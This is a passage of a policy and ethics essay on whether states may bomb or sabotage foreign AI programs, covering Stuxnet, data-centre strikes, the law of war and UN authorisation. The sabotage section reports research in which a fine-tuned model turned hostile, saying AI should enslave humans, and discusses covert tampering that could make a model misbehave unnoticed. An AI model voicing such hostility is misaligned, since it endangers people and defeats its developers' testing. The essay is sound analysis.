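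Forecasts need a different standard. The strike should still pass when the attacker replaces its own estimates of *q* and *w* with less favourable ones held by informed, disinterested people. On the invented figures, a strike on a nuclear power fails this standard because it passes on some serious estimates of *q* but not on others. A strike on a weak state that had defied a working ban could meet the standard.

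A defender of force may object that such standards suit criminal trials but not threats of extinction. Courts protect defendants because they think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. But missing a dangerous AI program could kill everyone, while bombing a harmless one would usually do much less damage. That seems to favour acting on weak evidence.

The objection leaves out the many false alarms that weak evidence produces. Suppose, again with invented figures, that governments examine 100 worrying programs over the years, and that one of them would cause a catastrophe. Their agencies recognise a dangerous program 90% of the time and mistake a harmless one for dangerous 10% of the time. The governments would then attack about eleven programs, ten of them harmless. If each strike has a 5% chance of starting a general war, there is about a 43% chance of at least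 one. With *s* at 50% and *r* at 80%, the chance of preventing the catastrophe is only 9%.

Suppose that under a stricter standard, governments would attack only one harmless program in a hundred, but also only seven dangerous ones in ten. They would attack about two programs in total. The chance of general war would fall to about 10%, while the chance of preventing the catastrophe would fall only from 9% to 7%. The looser policy prevents more deaths than it risks, but the stricter one does considerably better. Because most alarms are false, a stricter standard can save lives even when the feared disaster is extinction.

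The danger of false alarms increases when many governments can act alone, as *Article XII* would allow. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". If any member of a group can take an action alone, whoever most overestimates the action's value is likely to take it, even when everyone has good intentions. Ten governments might judge a program tolerable, and an eleventh that had misread the evidence could still bomb it. If only one government wants to attack, it should treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it is mistaken.

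People who did not produce the intelligence should also check it against the original sources. Such a check stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, though only at the last moment. Cotra wants evaluators of AI companies to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and catch poor work. A government planning an attack has much more reason to publish its evidence than a company seeking approval for a product, but it will worry about exposing its spies.

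Governments have sometimes accepted the drawbacks of disclosing secret intelligence. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson showed the Security Council secret photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence on Iraq to the same Council, and most of his main claims turned out to be wrong. Disclosure helps only if outsiders then have time to check the evidence. On 7 March, thirteen days before the invasion began, UN inspectors working in Iraq told the Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear program and that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

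## Is sabotage easier to justify than bombing?

The main objection to bombing an AI program is that it would kill people, first in the building and then in any war that followed. Sabotage might avoid these deaths. A government that secretly ruins a rival's chips destroys property that the owner can eventually replace, and the rival may not know whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang place covert sabotage well below bombing on their escalation ladder.

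An attack's effect on people matters more than its method. A cyberattack on a power supply may do more harm than a missile that hits an empty building and kills nobody, because it may kill patients in a hospital that shares the supply.

Sabotage may also achieve less. In the earlier invented example, a program has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an air strike prevents 40 million expected deaths but risks 50 million. Suppose sabotage has a 1% chance of starting a general war, compared with 5% for the strike, but only a 10% chance of stopping the program, compared with 50%. It then prevents 8 million expected deaths and risks 10 million. It still fails the test, but by 2 million expected deaths instead of 10 million. The result therefore depends a lot on how well sabotage works, and the best-documented case is an attack on Iran.

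### Stuxnet

In 2006 President George W. Bush saw two bad options for dealing with Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. He could support an Israeli air strike, or he could continue diplomacy, which might fail and would not reassure Israel. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that American officers offered him a third option, a computer worm. The United States and Israel developed it together, and President Obama later expanded the program. The worm, now known as Stuxnet, made centrifuges break while their operators saw normal readings. One of its designers said the Iranians were supposed to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, according to a New York Times article reprinted in a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) (D'Ascanio, 2015). The attack is not known to have killed anyone.

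Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought Stuxnet could explain the loss, though this type of centrifuge often broke anyway. The Times gives a similar number but dates the last wave of damage to the summer of 2010. It reports about 5,000 centrifuges spinning at the time, while Albright and his co-authors counted about 9,000 installed, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Iran therefore lost somewhere between a ninth and a fifth of its centrifuges.

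Estimates of the delay differ much more. Early ones ran from three to five years, and later ones shrank to months, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington. *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal, reports that American officials claimed eighteen months to two years. That is about as long as the Pentagon's longest estimate of the delay from the bombing of Iran in June 2025.

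Those who doubt that Stuxnet worked have good evidence. International inspectors found that Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose during the attacks, from 80 to 120 kilograms a month. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage inconclusive and suggests the worm may have benefited Iran on balance. Stuxnet clearly did not stop Iran from accumulating enriched uranium, which was what its makers feared, though output might have risen faster without it.

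They also lost control of the worm, which escaped from Natanz in 2010 and infected more than 100,000 computers around the world. *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures* (Roscini, 2014) explains that its designers had written it to do little harm to machines unlike those at Natanz. The direct damage elsewhere was therefore small, but the escape exposed the operation and let anyone study the code. Obama's advisers told him that the Israelis had probably modified the worm, and said they did not know whether Americans had taken part. Iran later launched cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company, which the Cato Institute regards as retaliation.

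The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations involve a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so that improving one usually worsens the others. This would be a serious problem for a government trying to stop an AI program. The operation against Natanz, which the Americans called Olympic Games, took about two years to break any centrifuges. A government that learns of a dangerous training run three months in advance would have to work much faster and do much more damage, so it would probably have less control over what else it hit. Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, replies that repeated operations can add up to a large effect, but repeating them also takes time.

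### From spying to armed attack

International law does not forbid espionage as such, although most countries punish it. A spy who enters a country without permission violates its sovereignty, but lawyers disagree about whether spying over a network does too. The Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of how international law applies to cyberwar, reports that its experts could not agree on whether planting software that monitors a system without damaging it is a violation.

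Sabotage is more serious. Roscini thinks an operation like Stuxnet at least violates the target's sovereignty. It is also an unlawful intervention if the attacker means to coerce the other state in a matter that state is entitled to decide for itself, which normally includes what technology to develop. A state's sovereignty covers private equipment on its territory as well as the government's own.

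Sabotage becomes a use of force when it physically damages things or injures people. SecurityWeek reports that the Tallinn experts agreed on this as a minimum, while accepting that the law has no precise threshold. Michael Schmitt, the Tallinn Manual's lead author, told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts were unanimous that Stuxnet was an act of force. By this standard, a government that wrecked a rival's chips with software would break the UN Charter's ban on force just as if it had used a small bomb.

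Deleting a model's weights is harder to classify as a use of force because it causes no physical damage. *Use of force*, an entry in the cyber law guide from the NATO-backed centre CCDCOE, includes a statement in which Australia considers harm to critical infrastructure and to a state's functioning as well as physical damage. Under that approach, deleting a model that ran much of a country's administration might count as a use of force, but deleting an unfinished model probably would not.

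A use of force counts as an armed attack only if its "scale and effects" are severe enough. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was severe enough, and Roscini doubts that it was. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* notes that some experts think crippling a state's critical infrastructure could qualify even if nothing is destroyed. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right to self-defence. By that standard, China could lawfully respond to the destruction of its chips with force, as long as its response was necessary and proportionate.

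Other governments said little about Stuxnet, and the legal scholar David Fidler suggested that they might be coming to accept a more lenient rule for cyber operations. Roscini disagrees, because no government admitted to the attack or offered a legal defence of it, so there was no claim for others to accept. Iran called the attack "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the UN Charter. Roscini concludes that neither using software nor aiming to prevent nuclear proliferation entitles an attacker to special treatment.

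The table applies these categories to an AI program. The first four acts are easier to keep secret than the last two, though Stuxnet stayed secret for only a few years.

| Act | Most likely legal category | Can the damage be undone? | Who might die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying research plans | Espionage, perhaps a violation of sovereignty | Nothing is damaged | Nobody |
| Interrupting computing for a few days | Violation of sovereignty; unlawful intervention if coercive | Mostly | Patients or others who depend on the same power or servers |
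| Deleting weights | As above; perhaps force if the effects are severe | Only if copies survive | Users of a system already in service |
| Destroying chips with software | Use of force; perhaps an armed attack | By replacing them, slowly | Staff, if equipment burns or fails |
| Bombing a data center | Use of force, normally an armed attack | Only by rebuilding | Staff, neighbours and users of its services |
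| Killing researchers | Unlawful killing, and usually a use of force | No | The researchers and anyone with them |

A government might try to justify sabotage as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state injured by a breach of international law may take to make the wrongdoer comply. The injured state must first ask the wrongdoer to stop and, except in urgent cases, give notice and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they must not involve force. Roscini thinks the duty to give notice is unrealistic for cyber operations, since a warned target can improve its defences, but notes that a state need not reveal exactly what it will do or when.

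These conditions rule out destroying chips. They also rule out most milder sabotage, because building a powerful AI system doesn't break any international obligation. However, a government might break one by knowingly letting a company endanger other countries.

Roscini doubts that even Iran's nuclear violations gave the United States a right to countermeasures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes different obligations on states with and without nuclear weapons, so a breach by Iran did not undermine the treaty for every other member in the way the law requires. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be different because every member would make the same promise in return for everyone else's. If one cheated, the others could probably take non-destructive countermeasures even without the special powers in *Article XII*. They would have no such right against a country that never joined.

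A state can more easily plead necessity for sabotage than for bombing. Necessity cannot excuse breaches of peremptory norms such as the ban on force, but sabotage that falls short of force does not breach that ban. The state would still have to meet the plea's other conditions.

### Force short of war

Walzer introduced *jus ad vim*, the theory of limited force, in his preface to the 2006 edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*. He was thinking of the no-fly zones and occasional air strikes that contained Iraq in the 1990s. Legally, these were acts of war, but he thought it common sense that they differed from full-scale war and had been a better choice than the 2003 invasion. In 2013, Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun suggested that limited force could be justified in response to wrongs too minor to justify war, provided it was unlikely to escalate.

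Helen Frowe replied in 2016 that the separate theory is redundant because the ordinary conditions of necessity and proportionality already account for how much harm an act does, so a small use of force needs less justification than a large one. For AI, the two approaches reach much the same conclusion. If people are liable to harm only in proportion to their responsibility, a company that takes a reckless risk may be liable to lose its chips even if few of its staff are liable to be killed. If the attacker turns out to be wrong, the company's owners can also be compensated, while people killed in a bombing cannot. These differences give sabotage a moral advantage over bombing, even if the sabotage is illegal.

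Critics worry that leaders will use force more readily when it is easy and deniable. When Obama learned that Stuxnet had escaped, he told his advisers, "I don't think we have enough information." He nevertheless ordered the attacks to continue, and another version of the worm hit Natanz within a week. A president who felt that uninformed would be unlikely to order a second air strike. According to a Council on Foreign Relations review, the journalist Kim Zetter's book on the attack called Stuxnet "remarkably reckless" and argued that the United States had legitimated digital attacks although no country is more vulnerable to them.

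Small risks also add up when governments take them repeatedly. If one act of sabotage has a 1% chance of starting a general war, ten acts together have almost a 10% chance, about twice the risk of the single air strike in the example. A government might well order ten, because a program is always close to starting another training run.

However, sabotage can replace something worse. Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 2020 that cyber operations can sometimes relieve pressure for conventional attacks, and Bush turned to Stuxnet partly because Israel wanted to bomb Natanz. If Israel would otherwise have bombed it, Stuxnet was clearly the better choice. But this defence works only when the alternative was an air strike. Governments that would never bomb a laboratory may still hack one, and for them the alternative is to talk or do nothing.

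Secrecy makes this worse because legislators, allies and independent scientists cannot question the evidence for an operation they have never heard of. A covert saboteur also could not publish the statement that *Article XII* requires after an attack. Secrecy does help the target's leaders avoid retaliating, as Syria's did after the Al Kibar raid, but they may not learn what they are supposed to stop doing. The Cato Institute argues that coercion in general works only if the target knows who is attacking and what the attacker wants.

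### Sabotage that nobody notices

Stuxnet's designers hid the damage from the people running the plant. Doing the same to an AI program could be dangerous, because developers rely on measurements to judge whether a model is safe. A saboteur who secretly altered a model or its training might leave them with a system that behaved differently from the one they thought they had tested.

There is some evidence that damaging one of an AI model's abilities can also change its behavior in unrelated areas. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, written without warning the user about the flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had not intended this. A saboteur who only wanted to make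 a rival's model worse at programming might likewise make it hostile without knowing it.

Degrading a model could make it safer if it became too weak to do much harm. But the saboteur probably could not check the result, and the developers, puzzled by the model's poor performance, might make it larger or give it more freedom. If they discovered the sabotage, they might shut out foreign scientists and outside evaluators and hurry to make up lost time. For a government worried about loss of control, each of these reactions would increase the danger.

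Sabotage that visibly stops a training run avoids most of the accident risk that comes from secretly tampering with a model. When a data center loses power, its operators know the run has stopped. They may rush to make up for lost time, but they won't deploy a damaged model believing it to be sound. A government that fears accidents therefore has good reason to rule out tampering with how a model behaves, even if it would accept cutting off the computing power.

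Tampering looks more attractive if the danger is that one state will monopolize advanced AI, since an unreliable weapon is less useful for conquest. But a government that did not know its system was faulty might use it, perhaps in a crisis between nuclear powers.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon said that both were "directly struck" and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it too (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). About a month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies, and the next day another attack hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in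 Iran strike, reports say*, 2026).

AWS divides each region into zones so that one can fail without taking down the others. The first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, so the usual backup arrangements failed, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies, the data company Snowflake and the taxi and delivery app Careem reported outages. Most customers eventually resumed work from other regions. But in September AWS said that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirates zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

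Iran was not trying to stop anyone from developing AI. Its state media said the American military was using AI systems hosted by AWS, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. State television also gave the stranger reason that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the centers to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Later that month an Iranian news agency listed about 30 more technology sites as legitimate targets.

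*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, says one of them reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards. Little is known about the strikes or what the buildings were used for.

### When is a data center a military objective?

These attacks took place during a war, so *jus in bello* governed them. It would also govern a surprise raid on an AI program, since one state's attack on another starts an armed conflict even if nobody has declared war. Its rules apply equally to both sides, regardless of which is in the right.

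An attacker may aim only at military objectives. An ordinary building qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" here means intended future use.

A data center that processes intelligence or runs software for choosing targets would qualify as a military target. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that it is not enough that the owner has a military contract, because the building itself must serve the armed forces. Amazon supplies cloud computing to the Pentagon, but there is no public evidence that American forces used the sites Iran hit, and the Pentagon generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. Under the prevailing view, an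 attacker who is unsure whether a building is military must treat it as civilian.

Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. If any part of such a building is a military objective, the whole building becomes one, but lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts against the attack. The United States and Israel hold that it does not if the attacker could not hit the military part separately. The ICRC and many lawyers would count it, and would also require the attacker to consider a more precise method, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone.

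On either view the attack must be proportionate. Under *jus in bello*, this means the expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm to civilians in or near the building counts, and so does foreseeable physical harm further away, such as the death of a patient whose hospital has lost its records. Being unable to use a banking app does not count, unless it leads to something worse, such as hunger. Attackers will often find the expected harm hard to judge, because cloud companies rarely reveal which services run where.

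Moffet and Travers are stricter. They think attacks on data centers are generally prohibited and that Iran's were probably war crimes. They argue that striking a shared building may be indiscriminate even when it contains military data, because a missile cannot hit only the military servers. This seems too broad as a general rule, since an army could protect the servers it uses to run a war by housing them with a hospital's. Their criticism of Iran is more convincing. Just Security agrees that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to have one.

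### Would a civilian training cluster qualify?

A cluster of chips that trains a model for sale to the public does not contribute to military action, so it is a civilian object. A government's sincere belief that the model will escape and kill everyone does not change that status. Destroying the cluster would make the attacker safer without giving it an advantage over enemy forces. The law therefore protects the program that a government worried about loss of control would most want to destroy.

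If the danger is a monopoly, the answer depends on what the rival plans to do. A cluster that is training a system for the armed forces resembles an arms factory and would probably be a military target during a war. Once training ends, it stops being a target unless the military still needs it, because past work on a weapon does not make a building a target. The hardest case is a general-purpose model that the armed forces may adopt later. An attacker would have to show that military use was close to certain, which would be easier if the company's last three models had all gone to the army. The same reasoning could make targets of clusters owned by American AI companies that supply the Pentagon.

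The US government also counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as oil exports, as military targets. Most other governments reject this view. If AI came to produce a large share of a country's income, the American view might cover almost any big data center, including those in the United States.

The proportionality rule might protect even a cluster that qualified as a military objective. Under the rule, an attacker may weigh civilian harm only against military advantage, so it could not cite preventing extinction to excuse hundreds of civilian deaths. A commander who accepted those deaths as the lesser evil could still be guilty of a war crime.

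A remote cluster used only for training would be much easier to attack proportionately than the Amazon sites, since it might have few staff and no outside users. The owner could reduce the risk to civilians by keeping training apart from public services. But a company may move work between its data centers from week to week, so the attacker would need to know what was running on the day of the attack.

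Owners should not expect compensation for property damaged in a lawful attack. The United States cut a British company's telegraph cables in 1898, during its war with Spain, and an arbitration tribunal decided in 1923 that the United States owed the company nothing. Abuwasel thinks companies with claims over the Gulf strikes would probably fare no better. This weakens the argument that owners can be compensated for lost property, unless the attacker promises to pay.

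### May an attacker target AI researchers?

Civilians are protected in war except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, designing or making weapons is normally too remote from the fighting to count. The work of an engineer at a commercial AI company is even more remote. Researchers in the armed forces lack this protection, because an enemy may attack soldiers in wartime whatever their job.

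Civilians have this protection whether or not they are innocent. An executive who knowingly orders a reckless training run may be morally liable to some force, but is still a civilian. Walzer would let an army attack munitions workers inside their factory. On the ICRC's reading of the law, an army may target the factory but not the workers, and must count their deaths when assessing proportionality.

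The ICRC's guidance makes no exception to the rule against targeting researchers, though some of the experts it consulted wondered whether the rule could hold in extreme cases, where one civilian's expertise might decide a war. They mentioned the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. An advocate of targeting AI researchers might cite this doubt, but most AI researchers are building commercial products in peacetime, not a bomb for a war already under way. Few of them are irreplaceable, since several companies are working on similar systems.

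Outside an armed conflict, the rules are stricter. Human rights law allows a state to kill someone only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, and a researcher at a desk poses no such threat. Killing researchers with a car bomb outside their laboratory would be murder, even if spies called it covert action, and would be much harder to justify than bombing an empty data center. A government that adopted the practice would also encourage its rivals to kill its own researchers.

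## Does sovereignty protect a dangerous AI program, and who could authorise force?

A government that wrecked a foreign AI program, even without hurting anyone, would be deciding by force what another country may do on its own territory. Sovereignty is a state's right to be free from such interference. The country running the program could argue that its own people should judge the danger under their own laws, and that foreigners may object but not intervene.

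### The case for leaving other countries alone

Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, answers four critics who thought he cared more about the rights of states than about those of people. He says he wants to protect the political community that usually underlies a state, whose members share a history and have a right to work out their own institutions. He argues that foreign soldiers who install a better government violate that right even if they mean well. The citizens were free to decide whether to rebel, and may have judged rebellion too risky or the government tolerable, but an invasion takes that decision away from them.

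Walzer also thinks foreigners are poor judges of another country's affairs. They don't know its conflicts and loyalties from experience, so they should presume that its government and people fit together, and act as if the state were legitimate whatever they privately think. Building an AI system doesn't resemble any of the cases in which he lets them drop this presumption: when a nation within the state is fighting to break away, when another foreign power has already intervened in a civil war, and when a government is massacring, enslaving or expelling masses of its own people.

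Foreigners could misjudge an AI program in the same way, calling it reckless because they weigh its benefits by their own needs. A country with few doctors may reasonably accept more risk for the sake of medical AI than a country with many, and a country with a shrinking workforce may badly need machines to do the work.

A ban on interference also protects weak states, because it applies regardless of who is stronger or has the better cause. Walzer says that without this neutrality there would be no rules of war, only "permissions addressed to the Forces of Good". Any government could claim those permissions, because every government believes it is on the side of good.

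Chinese state media made a similar argument after the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader. A March 2026 article with a Xinhua news agency dateline warned that if a powerful state may bypass the Security Council, every country that has differences with that state is exposed. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reprints the text as an example of AI-written official prose. China has ignored international rulings, including the 2016 award against its claims in the South China Sea, but that doesn't make the warning wrong.

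Governments have often abused exceptions to the rule against using force. In 2022 Russia defended its invasion of Ukraine partly by alleging that the United States was running military biological laboratories there, and UN officials said they knew of no such program. An exception for dangerous AI would be at least as easy to abuse, since nearly every rich country has large data centers and outsiders can't see what most of those centers are used for.

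Exposing a false claim used to justify one attack does not reliably prevent the next. The United States bombed Iran in 2025, although The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) had predicted that the failure to find forbidden weapons in Iraq had all but ruled out similar American operations.

### When the risk crosses the border

Walzer's argument protects a community's right to shape its own common life, but a system that might kill people in every country affects more than one community. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky sorts dangerous products by whom they endanger. If a product threatens only customers who know the risk, the decision is between them and the company. If it threatens people nearby, different cities and countries can try different laws. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for international negotiation and treaties.

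On this view, the right to self-government also counts against the program. Kenyans and Peruvians have as much right to shape their future as Americans and Chinese do, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. Even citizens of the country building the AI may have had little say if a company's board made the decision and the government failed to stop it.

Sovereignty is a weaker defence for a state accused of developing AI recklessly than for one accused of using AI to gain power. A dangerous training run already exposes foreigners to harm, whereas a state is normally entitled to grow stronger within its own borders. A state loses that entitlement if it plans to destroy other countries' independence, because it can't claim a right that it is preparing to take from everyone else.

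However, a state that exceeds its rights does not automatically give other states a right to use force, as the *Corfu Channel* ruling made clear. Other disputes over cross-border harm have ended without force. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the American border. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and set limits on the smelter's operation.

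France endangered Australia and New Zealand by testing nuclear weapons in the air over the South Pacific until 1974. Both countries took France to the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board, but neither government claimed a right to bomb the test site. France then moved its tests underground.

An AI system that might kill everyone would justify much stronger pressure from other states than smoke or fallout crossing a border. They could demand to see the evidence, send inspectors, impose sanctions and perhaps interrupt the work, and the country building it could not fairly answer that its program was none of their business. Even then, there would be objections to force besides sovereignty, including the right to life of people such as the cleaners at its facilities. The country would also lose sovereignty only over the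 dangerous work, so an attacker would gain no right to choose its government or occupy its land.

### A rule that every state could use

If the United States claimed a right to strike any foreign program that was close to producing an uncontrollable system, China could claim the same right, and it would probably have the more urgent target. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. If the danger grows with capability, the first program to become dangerous will probably be American.

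Private ownership might not protect American companies from attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that foreign governments may attack the United States if they believe its AI threatens their survival, whether or not they are right. They cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind is based in London.

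A supporter of the rule can consistently accept that it also applies to their own country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do, since they expect American projects to face sabotage too. Barnett and Scher think that a world of mutual sabotage threats could be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and disable it. Few American officials, however, would tell voters that China may rightly bomb a data center in Texas, and those who support the rule but won't say so are asking for a privilege for the United States.

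Supporters of a one-sided rule have to name a relevant difference between the two countries. American developers' greater care, if they are more careful, may not be enough, because a careful company with a far more capable system may still be running the greater risk. Both governments would also have to trust whoever compared the companies, and METR could not rule out serious misalignment at Anthropic even with access to internal material. Better safety work also would not reassure a government that fears domination, and China might find an American superintelligence more frightening if it reliably obeyed the American president.

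Democracy seems a more promising difference. *Pushing the UN to Act When It Must*, a Center for American Progress paper that discusses Kosovo, Rwanda and Darfur, argues that when states such as Russia or China block the Security Council, the responsibility to act passes to the democracies. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, unless it uses AI to stay in power, but the foreigners it might harm have no vote. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Elections also don't affect whether engineers can control a system.

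The United States could avoid these problems by accepting the limits first. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitoring runs above a hundredth of that. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and American companies had gone well past it by 2025. Those companies would have to stop their largest runs as soon as the ban took effect, and the United States would give up its lead. It could then object to a hidden cluster in China without defending one at home, and it would have agreed in advance that China could object to one in America.

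### The duty not to alarm others

A state that wants others to respect its sovereignty also has some responsibility for how threatening its program looks. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, develop this idea for weapons that use AI to find or choose targets. Their work is part of *jus ante bellum*, a recent branch of just-war theory about how a state may prepare for war. They accept that a state may develop such weapons to protect its people, but only if, before deploying them, it tests them rigorously and reviews whether they can comply with the law.

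A government must also try not to start a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions frighten others into steps that leave everyone less safe. Regan and Davidovic worry that alarmed rivals will rush their own weapons into service without enough testing. A government therefore has to consider how its work appears abroad as well as what it intends.

The same reasoning applies to frontier AI, where a frightened rival might cut the safety work that keeps a system under control. A government that ignored this duty would have little cause to complain about spying or sanctions. But, as Walzer argued, other countries' fear alone would not make it liable to attack. The duty also applies to governments that threaten to bomb data centers, because such threats give developers a reason to rush and hide their work.

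Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. It might, for example, make public promises or write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. But they caution that the gains from breaking such a promise could be larger than any penalty, and that the leaders who made it might change their minds or lose office.

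Rivals are unsure whether overwhelming power is possible, whether the United States alone will gain it, and how it would use it. A partly credible American promise of restraint might therefore be enough to keep them from attacking, though it would probably be hard to believe if everyone were certain that the United States alone would gain such power. The promise would not reassure a government that feared an accident, because a sincere promise not to dominate China does not make an AI system easier to control.

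### What the Security Council could do

A police officer may arrest a burglar, but not the reverse, because a recognised authority has given the officer that job. No state has such a job among other states, and only the UN Security Council can lawfully assign one. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, defended the Council's role after the invasion of Iraq. *When is it right to fight* quotes his September 2003 warning that states acting alone or in ad hoc coalitions, without waiting for the Council, were challenging the principles on which peace had rested since 1945.

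The Security Council's powers are broad enough to cover AI. They extend even to a catastrophe inside one country, as the UN's High-level Panel observed in the text on Global Policy Forum. The Council can also impose duties on every UN member, including states that have refused to sign a relevant treaty. In 1991 it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, and in 2004 it required all states to keep such weapons out of terrorists' hands. It could likewise limit AI training runs worldwide, order inspections and sanction countries that refused them. It could authorise force only if these measures failed.

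The United States and China would veto any Security Council resolution authorising force against themselves, and a permanent member does not have to abstain from such a vote. Russia could also use its veto to protect itself or an ally. The Council could therefore authorise force mainly against countries that no permanent member would protect, and these are unlikely to have the most advanced AI programs.

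The political scientist Inis Claude thought the veto was wise. He compared it to a fuse, which cuts the current before the wiring catches fire. An attack on a permanent member is the most likely to start a general war, so the veto blocks many strikes that would be expected to kill more people than they save. Unfortunately, it can also block inspections and sanctions, which are much less risky.

No state can veto a General Assembly resolution. Since a 1950 resolution, the Assembly has claimed the power to recommend collective measures, including force, when the Security Council is deadlocked. Most lawyers doubt that such a recommendation could make an otherwise illegal attack lawful.

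Even when a veto blocks authorisation, a government can learn from a Security Council vote whether other states share its view of a threat. In March 1999 Russia asked the Council to condemn NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and lost by twelve votes to three. The vote did not authorise the bombing, but it showed that NATO was not alone in its view of the emergency. If every member except the target thought an AI program intolerable, a government considering an attack would have more reason to trust its own judgment.

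### Making attackers answer for mistakes

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004) tried to design a middle course between waiting for the UN Security Council to authorise force and letting each state decide for itself. They start from the human rights of everyone affected rather than the interests of the state that wants to attack. Banta (2018) calls proposals of this kind "cosmopolitan preventive war".

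Under their scheme, a state that wanted to use preventive force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body investigate after the attack. If the investigators found that the state had misrepresented the threat or used excessive force, it would face penalties. States that had opposed the attack would also face penalties if the investigators found it justified. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

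A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit the money beforehand. The United States and Iran used a similar arrangement to settle financial claims after the hostage crisis of 1979–81. For AI, the deposit would have to cover a data center worth billions of dollars. If a government was willing to risk a war but refused to make the deposit, others would have reason to doubt its evidence.

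States also have selfish reasons to seek Security Council approval. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised. The United States was paying more than 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not authorised.

AI makes the scheme harder to apply. If the attacker presents its case in public before it strikes, the target can copy the weights and move them. Investigators could not test a system that the attack had destroyed, but they could still check the attacker's factual claims, including those about offers of talks. A dishonest government would be most tempted to invent such claims.

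The third problem is that if the danger is extinction, investigators could punish a state that bombed a harmless program, but nobody would survive to punish one that wrongly protected a lethal program. Under the scheme, governments would therefore face little risk of punishment for wrongly opposing a strike. Reviewers would have to hold them to account earlier, for instance by asking them to publish their reasons and say what evidence would change their minds.

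*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply in the same journal, raises a more basic objection. It argues that Buchanan and Keohane have not shown how a target can be liable to attack for aggression that is only expected, which any justification of preventive force must do. If the engineers in a data center have done nothing to lose their rights, a committee's approval can't take those rights away. A good procedure can make mistakes rarer by helping a government decide whether the danger is real, but the attacker still has to justify the deaths.

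### The Baruch Plan

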